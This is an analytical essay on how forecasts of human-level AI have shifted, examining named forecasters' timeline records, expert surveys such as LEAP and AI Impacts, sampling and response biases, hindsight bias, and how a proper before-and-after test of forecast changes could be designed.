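People's memories of their forecasts are a poor substitute for records made at the time, because people tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were. In an online discussion around 2022, one forecaster recalled that in 2015 he had expected AGI in about ten years, or around 2025. His latest median was around 2030. Another said he had moved his date later because of self-driving cars. In 2018 he had predicted full self-driving by 2023, but it was proving much harder than he had expected, and he thought the advances in text and images had only changed the order in which abilities would arrive. Although the first forecaster's date had also moved later, his expected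 wait had fallen from ten years to about eight. If he had assumed a constant yearly chance of AGI, the wait would have stayed at ten years and his date would have moved by seven years instead of five, so by that standard he had become slightly more optimistic. Neither account includes a forecast from before the breakthroughs of 2011 and 2012.

### Where large changes are on record

The large changes of mind that can be dated come from the era of language models. The most complete records are for Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who once worked at OpenAI, and his colleague Eli Lifland. Both helped write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in April 2025 in which AI surpasses humans within a few years. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their median dates for AGI, by which they mean AI at least as good as top human experts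 at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 (inferred) | None recorded |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 (inferred) | None recorded |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| First seven months of 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

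Kokotajlo, the best-documented forecaster, began to follow AI around 2013 and thought that AGI within his lifetime was plausible, but he has found no numerical forecasts from before 2018. His record therefore doesn't cover the years around the breakthroughs, which matter most here.

The earliest medians are also uncertain, because he didn't name one in 2018. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, he put a 30% probability on human-level AI by 2040. AI Futures Project guesses that this "maybe means something like" a median of 2070, while assuming a constant yearly chance gives about 2061. Early in 2020 he raised the probability to 40%, which AI Futures Project reads as a median of about 2050 and a constant yearly chance would make 2047. His median therefore moved about 20 years earlier by the first method and 14 by the second. The change was real in either case, because without new information,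 two more years without human-level AI would have lowered the 30% to about 28%.

By November 2020 he gave a 50% chance that a "point of no return", after which human decisions could no longer change how things turned out, would come by 2030. People often describe this as a fall in his AGI date from 2050 to 2030 within a single year, but the point of no return could come before or after AGI. His median for AGI itself was 2029 as of August 2021, according to an account he wrote later. Even with generous allowances for all this, in about three years he went from expecting AGI in the second half of the century, or close to it, to expecting it within a decade.

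In the middle of that period, OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model that wrote far more fluently than its predecessors, but AI Futures Project doesn't say how much it influenced him. Lifland's history is more helpful because he gives reasons. In 2021 his median was about 2060, and he deliberately discounted early dates because people who work on AI safety are likely to be those who expect AGI soon. In July 2022 he moved it to about 2050 because he and other forecasters had badly underestimated language models' progress on a mathematics test and a general knowledge test. By January 2024 his median was 2038, probably because progress, including GPT-4, had been faster than he expected.

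Some of his other reasons for changing his forecast have less to do with AI. He thinks he moved it to 2035 in mid-2024 at least partly because he was spending a lot of time around people who had earlier forecasts. In July 2025 he made it two years later, partly because he and his colleagues had corrected mistakes in their forecasting model. A survey would have recorded all of these as changes of opinion about AI, and a reader would naturally have looked for a breakthrough to explain them.

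Kokotajlo's unchanged forecast of 2027, like Legg's of 2028, needs careful interpretation. He kept that year from December 2022 until January 2025, while the wait shrank from about four and a half years to two and a half. If he had assumed the same chance every year, his date would have moved to 2029, so keeping it at 2027 reflects growing optimism. Between April 2025 and January 2026, his median moved more than two years later, clearly more than the nine months that passed. One reason he gave early in 2025 was an argument about the gaps between benchmarks and real work, though he suspected that a slowdown in gains from larger training runs had made him readier to accept it.

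Several newspapers then reported the change wrongly. AI Futures Project complains that they compared 2027, the scenario's single most likely year, with a later date from a newer model whose default settings were Lifland's rather than Kokotajlo's. The newspapers were therefore comparing one person's most likely year with another person's median. If they can make this mistake about forecasters who publish their probabilities, journalists' summaries of what researchers believed in 2010 and 2015 deserve very little trust.

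### Earlier, later, earlier

Kokotajlo and Lifland are unusual people whose changes might also be unusual, so FutureSearch collected forecasts from others who had given at least two dates with some indication of uncertainty. The 15 entries in its chart are FutureSearch itself, the Metaculus community and 13 individuals, including Bengio, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. The forecasts are of when AI will automate most purely cognitive labor, doing it better, faster and more cheaply than people can.

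From about 2023 to early 2025, most of the forecasters moved their dates earlier, though the researcher Tamay Besiroglu was an exception. During 2025, several moved theirs later, including Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community. Only Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier.

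Redwood Research's lower probability of full automation before 2028 is part of the same shift towards pessimism. AI improved throughout 2025, so these forecasters don't become more optimistic every time AI improves.

The tracker is imprecise, though. FutureSearch rounded the forecasts to four points in time, and admits that it is a bit of a stretch to say that some of the people use its definition. It also chose people whose track records it admires. The claim about early 2026 covers only those who changed their date, and someone who looked at the new evidence and kept the same date has no reason to publish a new forecast. But the tracker follows the same named people, so a change in direction can't come from newcomers joining the group. That problem is the main weakness of most comparisons across 2012.

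80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that Samotsvety, a team known for its forecasting record and led in part by Lifland, also placed AGI considerably earlier than it had in 2022. The article warns that Samotsvety's members are particularly interested in AI.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that the software engineering forecasts she had published seven weeks earlier were much too conservative. In January, the best AI model succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a human engineer around five hours. She had expected that task length to reach 24 hours by the end of the year. A model released soon afterwards already managed about 12 hours, though the true value could have been anywhere from 5 to 66.

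*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland moved his by a similar amount. An automated coder is an AI so good that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Some of the change came from new measurements, which showed that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling about every four months rather than every five and a half. Kokotajlo also changed his estimate of what an automated coder must be able to do. He had thought it would need to handle tasks that take a person three years, but after seeing the new model he decided that one year would be enough. Forecasters can therefore move a date earlier because AI is advancing faster or because they think the goal requires less capability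 than they had assumed, and a survey that asks only for a date can't distinguish between these reasons.

### A panel of experts

All these forecasters chose when to publish. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) avoids that problem because the Forecasting Research Institute decides when to ask. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the panel as a three-year survey of leading AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, who are people with exceptional records in predicting world events. Many of the same people answer each time.

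The panel began in summer 2025. Its eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, repeated a question from the first wave about how much AI will matter by 2040. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the results. Panelists spread their probabilities over a scale on which level 7 is the technology of a decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is the technology of a century, such as electricity, level 9 is agriculture, and level 10 is the rise of humans.

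Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The public's average hardly changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. The share of experts who thought level 8 the most likely rose from 38% to 53%. The superforecasters' most common choice moved from level 7 to level 8.

These average changes are modest, but some participants changed their forecasts considerably. Fifteen percent raised their forecast by more than a full level and 11% lowered theirs by more than a level, while the remaining 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast. A repeated cross-section would have shown only the small net rise, not these individual changes in both directions.

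Because the question has a fixed end date, someone who had learned nothing in nine months would have lowered their forecast slightly, since less could happen before 2040. The panelists had therefore become somewhat more bullish. But they didn't necessarily expect AGI sooner. They might have kept their dates and decided that AI would bring about more change once it arrived.

The institute also asked about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that can outperform all but the best tenth of professionals at 90% or more of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Despite its title, the article includes no earlier answers to this question from the same people, so it can't show that they changed their dates.

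The 2050 date also assumes that AGI will arrive before 2100, which the median expert considered only 80% likely. The overall probability reaches 50% when the probability under that assumption reaches 62.5%, since 62.5% of 80% is 50%. Under that assumption, the experts gave 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so interpolating gives a date around 2057. Comparing 2050 with the median dates from other surveys therefore makes these experts look about seven years more optimistic than they are.

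Panelists predicted when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Experts might take years to agree about a machine that already meets the definition, or might never agree on what counts. The institute had earlier revised its first LEAP report after critics pointed out an error connected with a question that also asked people to predict other people's judgments.

Superforecasters' answers from 2022 give some idea of the change since then, although the people were not matched with later respondents. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the median superforecaster in a 2022 forecasting tournament gave a 20.5% probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. Four years later, the LEAP superforecasters' answers imply a probability of about 40% that half of a panel would be convinced by 2047. That is about double the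 earlier figure, but the two forecasts are for different events.

### November 2026

The largest recent changes came after LEAP's eighth wave. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had reported that Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Brendan Halstead expected the main milestones only slightly earlier than before. From August, all three also assumed that AI would advance as fast as was technically feasible, whereas some of them had previously allowed for political or other deliberate delays. That change in assumption makes their dates earlier even if none of them has changed their opinion about the technology.

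Three months later they changed their forecasts much more. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) responded to METR's estimate that Anthropic was now making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. This means AI good enough that a company would rather have only automated researchers than only the best human ones. In August Kokotajlo, the most optimistic of them, had given this a 50% chance before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

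This change is easier to judge than any from 2012 because they had written down their expectations beforehand, and nobody has found a comparable record for AlexNet. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance that, by November 2026, AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's estimate implied. An outsider can therefore see that the evidence surprised them and ask whether they changed their forecasts by a sensible amount.

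Others moved in the same direction. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) calls METR's estimate a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner, because AI was already speeding up that research much more than he had realized. Todd had decided in October, before METR's estimate, that his March 2025 forecasts were too slow, although he was the only person on FutureSearch's chart who had become more optimistic during 2025.

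Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting. He also thinks many of them should have changed their forecasts earlier and are only now catching up, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months. If he is right, the date of a change in someone's forecast is a poor guide to its cause. Researchers who moved their dates in 2015 or 2016 may have been responding to AlexNet about three years late, and a survey that first reached them in 2016 would have missed the change.

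## How much of the change could come from who was asked?

No survey from before the breakthroughs was repeated with the same people afterwards, so part of the apparent move towards later dates may come from a change in who answered. Researchers enter and leave the field, organizers choose whom to invite, and only some people reply. Unsolicited public predictions come only from people who chose to make them.

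### Separating changes of mind from changes in membership

Suppose a survey's respondents fall into subgroups. Let w be a subgroup's share of the respondents and m its average date. Between a first and a second survey, the overall average changes by

Σ w̄ × (m₂ − m₁) + Σ m̄ × (w₂ − w₁)

Here w̄ and m̄ are a subgroup's average share and average date across the two surveys, and Σ means the sum over all subgroups. The first sum is the change that comes from subgroups giving different dates in the second survey than in the first. The second is the composition effect, which comes from changes in the subgroups' shares.

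In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a collection of public predictions, the median date predicted since 2000 was 2033 for 13 AGI researchers and 2051 for 16 other AI researchers. If these medians were averages, a sample with equal numbers of both groups would give an average of 2042. A sample with only 10% AGI researchers would give 2049, although nobody had changed their mind. The difference is 0.4 × (2051 − 2033), or 7.2 years. If everyone had also become five years more optimistic, the average would still have moved about two years later.

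The formula is exact for averages but only approximate for medians. In Müller and Bostrom's results, weighting the four groups' average dates by number of replies gives 2081, the same as the overall average. Weighting the medians the same way gives 2045, but the overall median was 2040. Using averages instead of medians also changes which group looks more optimistic. The general-AI conference participants had a median date ten years earlier than the most-cited authors, but an average date one year later (2073 compared with 2072). People could choose any year up to 5000, so a few very late answers had a large effect on the averages.

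### Who was invited

Müller and Bostrom's median would have been between 2048 and 2050, instead of 2040, if they had left out the general-AI conferences. The other three groups had medians of 2048, 2050 and 2050, and the median of a combined sample always lies between the lowest and highest medians of its groups.

The machine-learning authors who answered in the same format in 2016 gave 2056, 16 years later than Müller and Bostrom's overall median. Leaving out the general-AI conferences narrows the gap by eight to ten years, so at least half of it comes from whom Müller and Bostrom invited. This assumes that few of the 2016 respondents worked on AGI, which seems safe because Müller and Bostrom describe the people who pursue it directly as a small minority.

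In summer 2018, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked both kinds of researcher the same questions within a few weeks of each other for *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). They received 119 complete responses from people at two mainstream AI conferences in Stockholm and 45 from people at a conference on human-level AI in Prague, which included that year's AGI conference. One question was when a single system would be able to do 99% of the tasks people are paid for at least as well as a typical person. After adjusting for job, region and gender, the Prague group expected a 54% shorter wait than the Stockholm group.

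For the other systems that could do at least 90% of paid tasks, the Prague group's predicted waits were 46 to 50% shorter, which would cut a fifty-year wait by about 25 years. The gap was smaller, and not quite statistically significant, for AI that could do half of all paid tasks. So the choice of conference has its largest effect on the kind of question that the surveys before and after 2012 asked. But conference, job, region and gender together explained at most 16% of the variation in people's median forecasts, so most of the disagreement was between people with similar backgrounds.

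Non-experts can look as optimistic as AGI researchers. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, used Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI, which covers most professions rather than every task. He suspected that experts who didn't work on AGI would be more cautious than Müller and Bostrom's respondents. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, his survey drew replies from 200 authors at AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and 548 readers of an online article about a poker-playing program. The readers' median forecast for HLMI was 2039. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) gives the experts' medians as 2061 in AI and 2065 in robotics.

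Walsh's result supports his suspicion, but it also makes the whole move towards later dates harder to explain away. His AI authors gave a date 11 years later than Müller and Bostrom's most-cited authors and Greek researchers had given in 2013. Both surveys used the same definition, and none of these three groups came from AGI conferences, so neither a harder definition nor a surplus of AGI enthusiasts can explain the difference.

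The remaining difference could still be chance, because the two earlier groups gave only 55 replies between them. The groups were also selected differently, since conference authors are younger and more varied than the hundred most-cited people in the field. But some of the pessimism may be real even after the most obvious selection effect is removed.

### Who joined the field, and who left

AI Impacts invites people who have recently published at particular conferences, so the group it surveys changes every time. In 2016 it contacted 1,634 authors from two conferences, and in 2022 it contacted a random half of the authors from the same two. It received 738 replies in 2022 and reports a response rate of about 17%, which implies about 4,300 invitations and roughly 8,700 authors across both conferences. Even if everyone contacted in 2016 had still been publishing there, they would have made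 up less than a fifth of the authors in 2022.

This growth could have made the average forecast earlier or later. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* points out that if only the people most optimistic about a field enter it, the field's average will be too optimistic, even if people's guesses are unbiased overall. Neural networks were an unpromising career before 2012, so the people who worked on them probably had unusual faith in them. Once companies paid well for the same skills, people with less faith had a reason to join, and they would have made the average forecast later. But AlexNet may also have attracted people by convincing them that human-level AI was close.

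Comparing newcomers' answers with veterans' shows which effect was larger, if either was. Grace and colleagues report that the median career among the 2016 respondents was six years, so about half had started around 2010 or later. Seniority, measured from the start of a person's PhD, didn't predict the date they gave for HLMI, which in this survey covered every task. In the 2019 survey, the number of years since a researcher's first degree made no significant difference either, and Grace and colleagues found the same for time in the field in 2023. If newcomers and veterans give the same dates, a change in the share of newcomers doesn't change the average.

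The 2016 estimate is imprecise, however. For each standard deviation of extra seniority, the 95% margin of error runs from a wait 15% shorter to one 42% longer. For a forty-year wait, that means anywhere from 34 to 57 years. Newcomers could therefore have shifted the forecasts by several years in either direction.

These surveys also miss people who had already left the field. A researcher who retired in 2014 after twenty years of work on logic-based AI would have counted towards the field's average in 2011 but not in 2016. And if the veterans had disagreed with the newcomers in 2013 but adopted their view by 2016, the later survey would show no difference between the two groups.

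#### Where researchers studied

The largest demographic gap is between regions. In 2016, researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave, in aggregate, a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who took theirs in North America. Grace and colleagues used the first degree as a stand-in for where people came from because many of the Asian respondents worked elsewhere by the time of the survey.

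*Forecasting AI Progress* found a gap in the same direction in 2019 and describes the Asian group's waits as 49% shorter than the North American group's. That figure seems to come from reading a logarithm as a percentage. Converting the paper's estimates properly gives a little under 40%. Zhang and colleagues also note that none of their demographic results would remain statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons they made. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found a gap of 11 years between researchers who had studied in Asia and everyone else.

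Gruetzemacher and colleagues looked at where people currently lived and saw the opposite pattern. For all five kinds of AI system in their survey, residents of Asia gave later dates than residents of North America. The sample was small and they didn't test that difference directly, but it suggests that the gap has more to do with where people trained than with where they live.

A large gap between two groups' forecasts has a large effect on the average only if the groups' shares of respondents change a lot. If each group kept the dates it gave in 2016, raising the share of Asian graduates by ten percentage points and lowering the share of North American graduates by ten would move the average 4.4 years earlier. Between the 2016 and 2019 surveys, the Asian share rose from 30.5% to about 32.5% and the North American share fell by a similar amount, which would move the average only about a year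 earlier.

The effect could be larger in comparisons with Müller and Bostrom's survey, but it would make the move towards pessimism look smaller than it was. Americans were strongly represented among the most-cited authors in that survey. If North Americans were already more pessimistic than Asian researchers in 2013, a 2016 sample with the same mix of regions would have given an even later date. Nobody can make this adjustment from Müller and Bostrom's published results, because they don't divide the answers by region.

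### Who replied

Most people who receive a survey about the future of AI don't reply. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 15% did. If the other 85% would have given dates ten years later on average than those who replied, the average for everyone invited would have been 8.5 years later than the reported one. Nonresponse could therefore cause a large error, but only if the people who didn't reply had different opinions from those who did.

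AI Impacts argues that people's decisions about whether to take part probably had little or no effect on the survey's results. Its staff wrote to every author individually, offered payment and sent several reminders. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. People could look at the first questions before deciding whether to take part, but only about 15% of those who looked left without answering any. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end.

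For AI Impacts' 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues also used public information to compare 406 respondents with 399 authors who hadn't replied. The respondents had been in the field for an average of 8.6 years, compared with 11.1 for the others, and their work had fewer citations. These differences shouldn't matter much, because neither seniority nor citations predicted the dates people gave. Women made up 5% of the respondents but 10% of the others.

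In 2023, people who had studied in Asia were only 84% as likely to reply as the average author. Since they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, their absence made the survey look too pessimistic, but by less than two years whatever their share of the field. (If they were 40% of the authors, the error would be about eight months.)

These checks cover only publicly available information. Someone like Dreyfus, who thinks the exercise is foolish, may have the same citation count and kind of degree as someone who enjoys it. When AI Impacts asked people why they had declined the 2024 survey, only twelve answered, and two of them said they declined partly because they objected to what such research might lead to.

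AI Impacts also focuses mainly on whether people who worry about AI have inflated the survey's estimates of the risk of human extinction. Its best argument is that respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same median risk, 5%, as the whole sample. That is good evidence against bias in the risk estimates, but it doesn't rule out a similar bias in the forecast dates.

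A steady bias has little effect on the measured change over time, though. The response rate fell from 21% in 2016 to 15% in 2023. If the people who didn't answer always expected HLMI ten years later than those who did, the reported date would have been 7.9 years too early in 2016 and 8.5 years too early in 2023, so the reported change would be off by only about seven months. The kind of person who replies would have had to change a great deal in one year to produce the 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023.

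Comparisons with the earlier surveys don't have this protection, because response rates varied between groups. Participants in the general-AI conferences received 20% of Müller and Bostrom's invitations and sent 42% of the replies. Weighting each group's median by its invitations instead of its replies moves the average of the medians from 2045 to 2048. Uneven response rates therefore made the survey look two or three years too optimistic, in addition to the effect of inviting these participants at all.

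### Who published a prediction unasked

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organization concerned with the risks of advanced AI, paid two people to gather public predictions of human-level AI, and they found 95. AI Impacts later reduced these to 65 by removing duplicates, survey results, statements that weren't about general AI, and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years. It also added a few missing predictions.

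Few of these people had stated a probability, so AI Impacts had to interpret their words. It recorded the year by which each person seemed to think human-level AI would more likely than not exist. Someone who said that AI would obviously exist before 3000 would be recorded as predicting 3000, though they may have expected it much sooner. The recorded dates are best read as the latest dates people could have meant.

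AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* includes a further breakdown by Stuart Armstrong, who had studied the collection earlier. The medians in the table cover predictions since 2000, while Armstrong's percentages cover all years.

| Who made the prediction | Median date since 2000 | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
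|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | About 2030 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

The medians for futurists and for others come from only six people each. AI Impacts also found that the gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers was about five years between the most optimistic members of each group and at least sixty years between the most pessimistic.

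AI Impacts found an error in a 2012 paper by Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, which had concluded that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts'. If that conclusion had been right, it would have mattered much less whom a survey asked. But Kurzweil, Brooks and three others appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column in their spreadsheet, which recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether the person who made it was an expert. They agreed that this was a mistake, and Armstrong made his new breakdown to replace the original comparison.

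People who volunteer a prediction also tend to give earlier dates than similar people who answer a survey. AI Impacts compared the two groups as well as it could and found a gap of roughly a decade. For example, the AI researchers Kruel interviewed gave a median of 2062, compared with 2051 for AI researchers in the collection. Participants at AGI-09 gave 2040, compared with 2033 for AGI researchers. About half of the comparisons showed no clear difference. Kruel's interviews are counted in both groups, which probably makes the gap look smaller than it is.

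Famous statements probably give earlier dates than surveys because people who expect human-level AI soon have something exciting to announce, so they are more likely to speak up than people who expect it in a century. A history of forecasts that starts with famous statements and ends with surveys would therefore show the predicted dates moving about ten years later, even if opinion had never changed.

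#### Why the collection can't show a shift after 2012

Of the 65 predictions, Muehlhauser counted 23 from Kruel's interviews of 2011 and 2012, 18 from a fairly close group of futurists who had met on internet mailing lists in the 1990s, and 5 from the earliest AI scientists. That leaves 19 others, but Muehlhauser gives 29, presumably by mistake, since his four numbers add up to 75.

He suspects that the searchers collected the predictions that were easiest for them to find. MIRI had created LessWrong, where Kruel published most of his interviews, and one of MIRI's founders belonged to the group of futurists. If the searchers had spent their time among machine-learning researchers instead, they might have found quite different predictions.

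The timing of the predictions is an even greater problem. Armstrong and Sotala had already used the original collection for their 2012 paper, so only the few predictions that AI Impacts added could date from after AlexNet. AI Impacts compares predictions from before and after 2000 and finds similar waits in both groups. But nearly all of the later predictions also came before the breakthroughs, so the comparison can't show whether forecasts changed after 2012.

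Adding predictions from after 2012 wouldn't solve the problem by itself, because journalists and podcast hosts now ask many more people about human-level AI than they did in 2005, including people who would never have raised the subject themselves. For a fair comparison, someone would have to search for predictions from both periods in the same way and compare people in similar jobs.

### Predictions that have already failed

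Armstrong and Sotala also found that predictions in the same collection that had already proved wrong had waits much like those in the collection as a whole. They inferred that current predictions were likely to be wrong in similar ways. AI Impacts replied that the similarity is a selection effect, because a prediction with a short wait fails sooner and so is more likely to be counted among the failures.

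AI Impacts illustrates the point with an imaginary field in which people always divide their predictions equally between 10, 20 and 30 years. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts human-level AI in 10 years, another in 20 and a third in 30, and that someone looks back in 2011, when it still hasn't arrived.

| Year of prediction | "In 10 years" | "In 20 years" | "In 30 years" |
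|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| 1990 | Failed | Failed | Still open |
| 2000 | Failed | Still open | Still open |

Three of the six failed predictions were for 10 years, two for 20 and one for 30, so they average 16.7 years. All nine predictions average 20 years. The failed ones look more optimistic than the full set, even though people's forecasting habits never changed.

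The failed predictions would match the whole collection only if newer predictions had unusually short waits. The smallest batch from 2010 that would produce a match has six predictions of 10 years, three of 20 and none of 30. Armstrong and Sotala found that the failures look just like the whole collection and inferred that recent forecasters are like earlier ones, but the match suggests that they differ. The distortion would disappear if the batches were a century apart, because every old prediction would have come due. But in the MIRI collection, the typical wait and the typical time between predictions are both around twenty years.

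Of the forecasts made in 2012 and 2013, the only ones that can have failed by the end of 2026 are those that predicted human-level AI within about 14 years. A list of failed forecasts from that period would therefore include only the most optimistic ones, and would make researchers at the time of AlexNet look far more optimistic than they were.

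## How could the claim be tested properly?

A proper test would compare forecasts that the same people made before and after the breakthroughs. It would take people who were publishing AI research in 2011 and estimate how much their forecasts changed on average between about 2011 and 2015, beyond what passing time explains. Researchers would have to define that population in advance, because vision researchers and philosophers of AI may well have reacted differently. Stopping at 2015 gives people three years to respond to AlexNet and excludes most later shocks, such as the victory of DeepMind's AlphaGo over a Go champion in March 2016.

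The easiest thing to compare is the length of the wait. Let R be the years remaining in someone's second forecast. Let E be the years that would have remained if the person had learned nothing since the first forecast except that human-level AI hadn't arrived. The change is

d = ln(R / E)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A negative d means that the person became more optimistic. If E is 30 years and R is 24, d is −0.22, which is a wait 20% shorter than expected.

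Logarithms stop a few extreme answers, like the very late dates in the survey by Müller and Bostrom, from determining the result. If one person in a hundred changes their answer from 2500 to 3000, the average date rises by five years, but the average wait measured with d rises by less than 1%. "Never" has no logarithm, so the analysts would have to separately count anyone who switched to or from that answer.

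### Why it is too late to ask

Müller and Bostrom could have run this test cheaply in 2015 by sending the same people their questionnaire again. They had sent most people a unique link, so they knew who had replied in every group except the Greek association. They also suggested repeating the exact questionnaire later. They published the raw answers without names, except where people had chosen to give their names, so hardly anyone else could have matched old answers to new ones.

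Repeating the questionnaire now would also capture the effects of later developments, such as ChatGPT, AI agents and AI proofs of famous conjectures. No calculation can separate AlexNet's share of the change in forecasts from the rest.

Asking people now what they believed in 2014 invites hindsight bias, which Roese and Vohs (2012) define in *Hindsight Bias* as the belief that an event was more predictable than it seemed beforehand. One form is misremembering your own forecast.

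Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, tested that form directly. In 1972 they asked Israeli students for the probabilities of various outcomes of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Mao Zedong or an agreement on a joint space program. After the trips they unexpectedly asked the students to remember those probabilities, or to reconstruct them if they had forgotten. After two weeks, 67% of students remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened. After three to six months, 84% did. The difference between the two delays falls just short of statistical significance, but both are much shorter than the twelve years since a 2014 forecast.

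Human-level AI has no settled outcome, as a state visit does, so a study of the pandemic may be a closer parallel. In *Learning from the past?*, Sprengholz, Henkel and colleagues (2023) asked Germans at the end of 2022 to recall the views on COVID-19 they had reported in 2020. People's memories had shifted towards the side they were now on. Vaccinated people tended to overestimate how risky they had thought the disease was and how much they had trusted science, while unvaccinated people tended to underestimate both. Paying people for accurate recall reduced the distortion. A survey of AI researchers could try that, though nobody knows how well it would work for opinions this old.

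Experts are prone to hindsight bias too. Collins reports in *Expert Political judgment*, a set of notes on the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasters, that many experts claimed to have given higher probabilities to what happened than they had. AlexNet seems especially likely to distort people's memories of what they expected. Roese and Vohs find that a surprise can increase hindsight bias once people have a coherent explanation for it, and people now have a tidy explanation of AlexNet based on large networks, large datasets and fast chips.

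Psychologists disagree less about the strength of hindsight bias than their summaries suggest. In *The hindsight bias*, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) combined 122 studies and called the overall effect small, with a correlation of 0.17. In *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004) combined 95 studies and found a mean effect size of 0.39. A correlation of 0.17 converts to an effect size of about 0.35 if the groups compared are equally large, so the two results nearly agree.

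A famous experiment from 1975 has replicated less reliably. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three replications, two of which failed. But that experiment asked people to imagine what they would have predicted rather than to remember actual predictions. The memory effect can appear without the other forms of hindsight bias. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated outcomes as less foreseeable after learning them, the reverse of the usual bias, yet their recalled expectations still shifted towards what had happened.

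The worst way to test the AlexNet claim would be to compare people's written forecasts from 2011 with their recollections of what they predicted in 2014. AI has advanced so fast since then that they would probably remember being more optimistic than they were, and the comparison would show a shift towards optimism that never happened. If people had to recall both forecasts, the bias would affect both and might hide a real change.

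### Searching for what people wrote at the time

The best remaining design is to look for pairs of old statements, starting with a list of everyone who gave a dated forecast before autumn 2012. Kruel's interviews are an obvious first source, because he published the names along with the answers. The index on LessWrong includes the AI researchers Nils Nilsson, Pat Hayes and Michael Littman. The interviews ran from 2011 to 2013, according to LessWrong's *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (XiXiDu was Kruel's username), so the searchers would have to check each date and leave out any interviews that came too late.

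The AGI-09 survey wasn't anonymous either, so its organizers may still know who gave which date. The Winter Intelligence survey was anonymous, so its 35 respondents probably can't be matched to their answers.

The AI Impacts file of MIRI's collection of public predictions still lists, on its last sheet, the repeat predictions that the group removed. Most of these repeats must come from before AlexNet, so they can't show its effect. But they could show how much people's predicted dates change when nothing dramatic has happened, which any test needs as a baseline.

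The next step is to search papers, talks, interviews and blog posts for a second forecast that each person made between 2013 and 2016. The searchers should spend the same effort on everyone. Otherwise they will find more about famous people, and may stop looking when they find the change they expected. If they find several forecasts by the same person, they should use the one closest to the end of 2015. They could also ask the people on the list for old slides and emails, but not for their recollections.

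Two coders then turn each statement into a date, working separately and following rules written in advance. An assistant first removes the speaker's name, the date of the statement and any mention of recent events, so that the coders can't tell whether they are reading something from 2011 or 2015. The rules might look like this, with invented statements:

| Statement | What the coders write down |
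|---|---|
| "Even odds by 2045" | Median date of 2045 |
| "In about 30 years" | Median 30 years after the statement |
| "Certainly by 2100" | Median no later than 2100 |
| "Not before 2050" | Median no earlier than 2050 |
| "Decades away" | Median at least 20 years after the statement |
| "Never" | Later than any date |

The rules matter because different readers get different dates from the same words. AI Impacts' median for the MIRI collection is 2037 if the date is the year by which people seemed to think AI was more likely than not, but 2033 if it is the year until which they seemed to think AI was less likely than not. Armstrong and Sotala instead gave each statement a single median date, and their method gives 2030 on the revised collection. Switching rules between the first and second statements could therefore create a change of several years.

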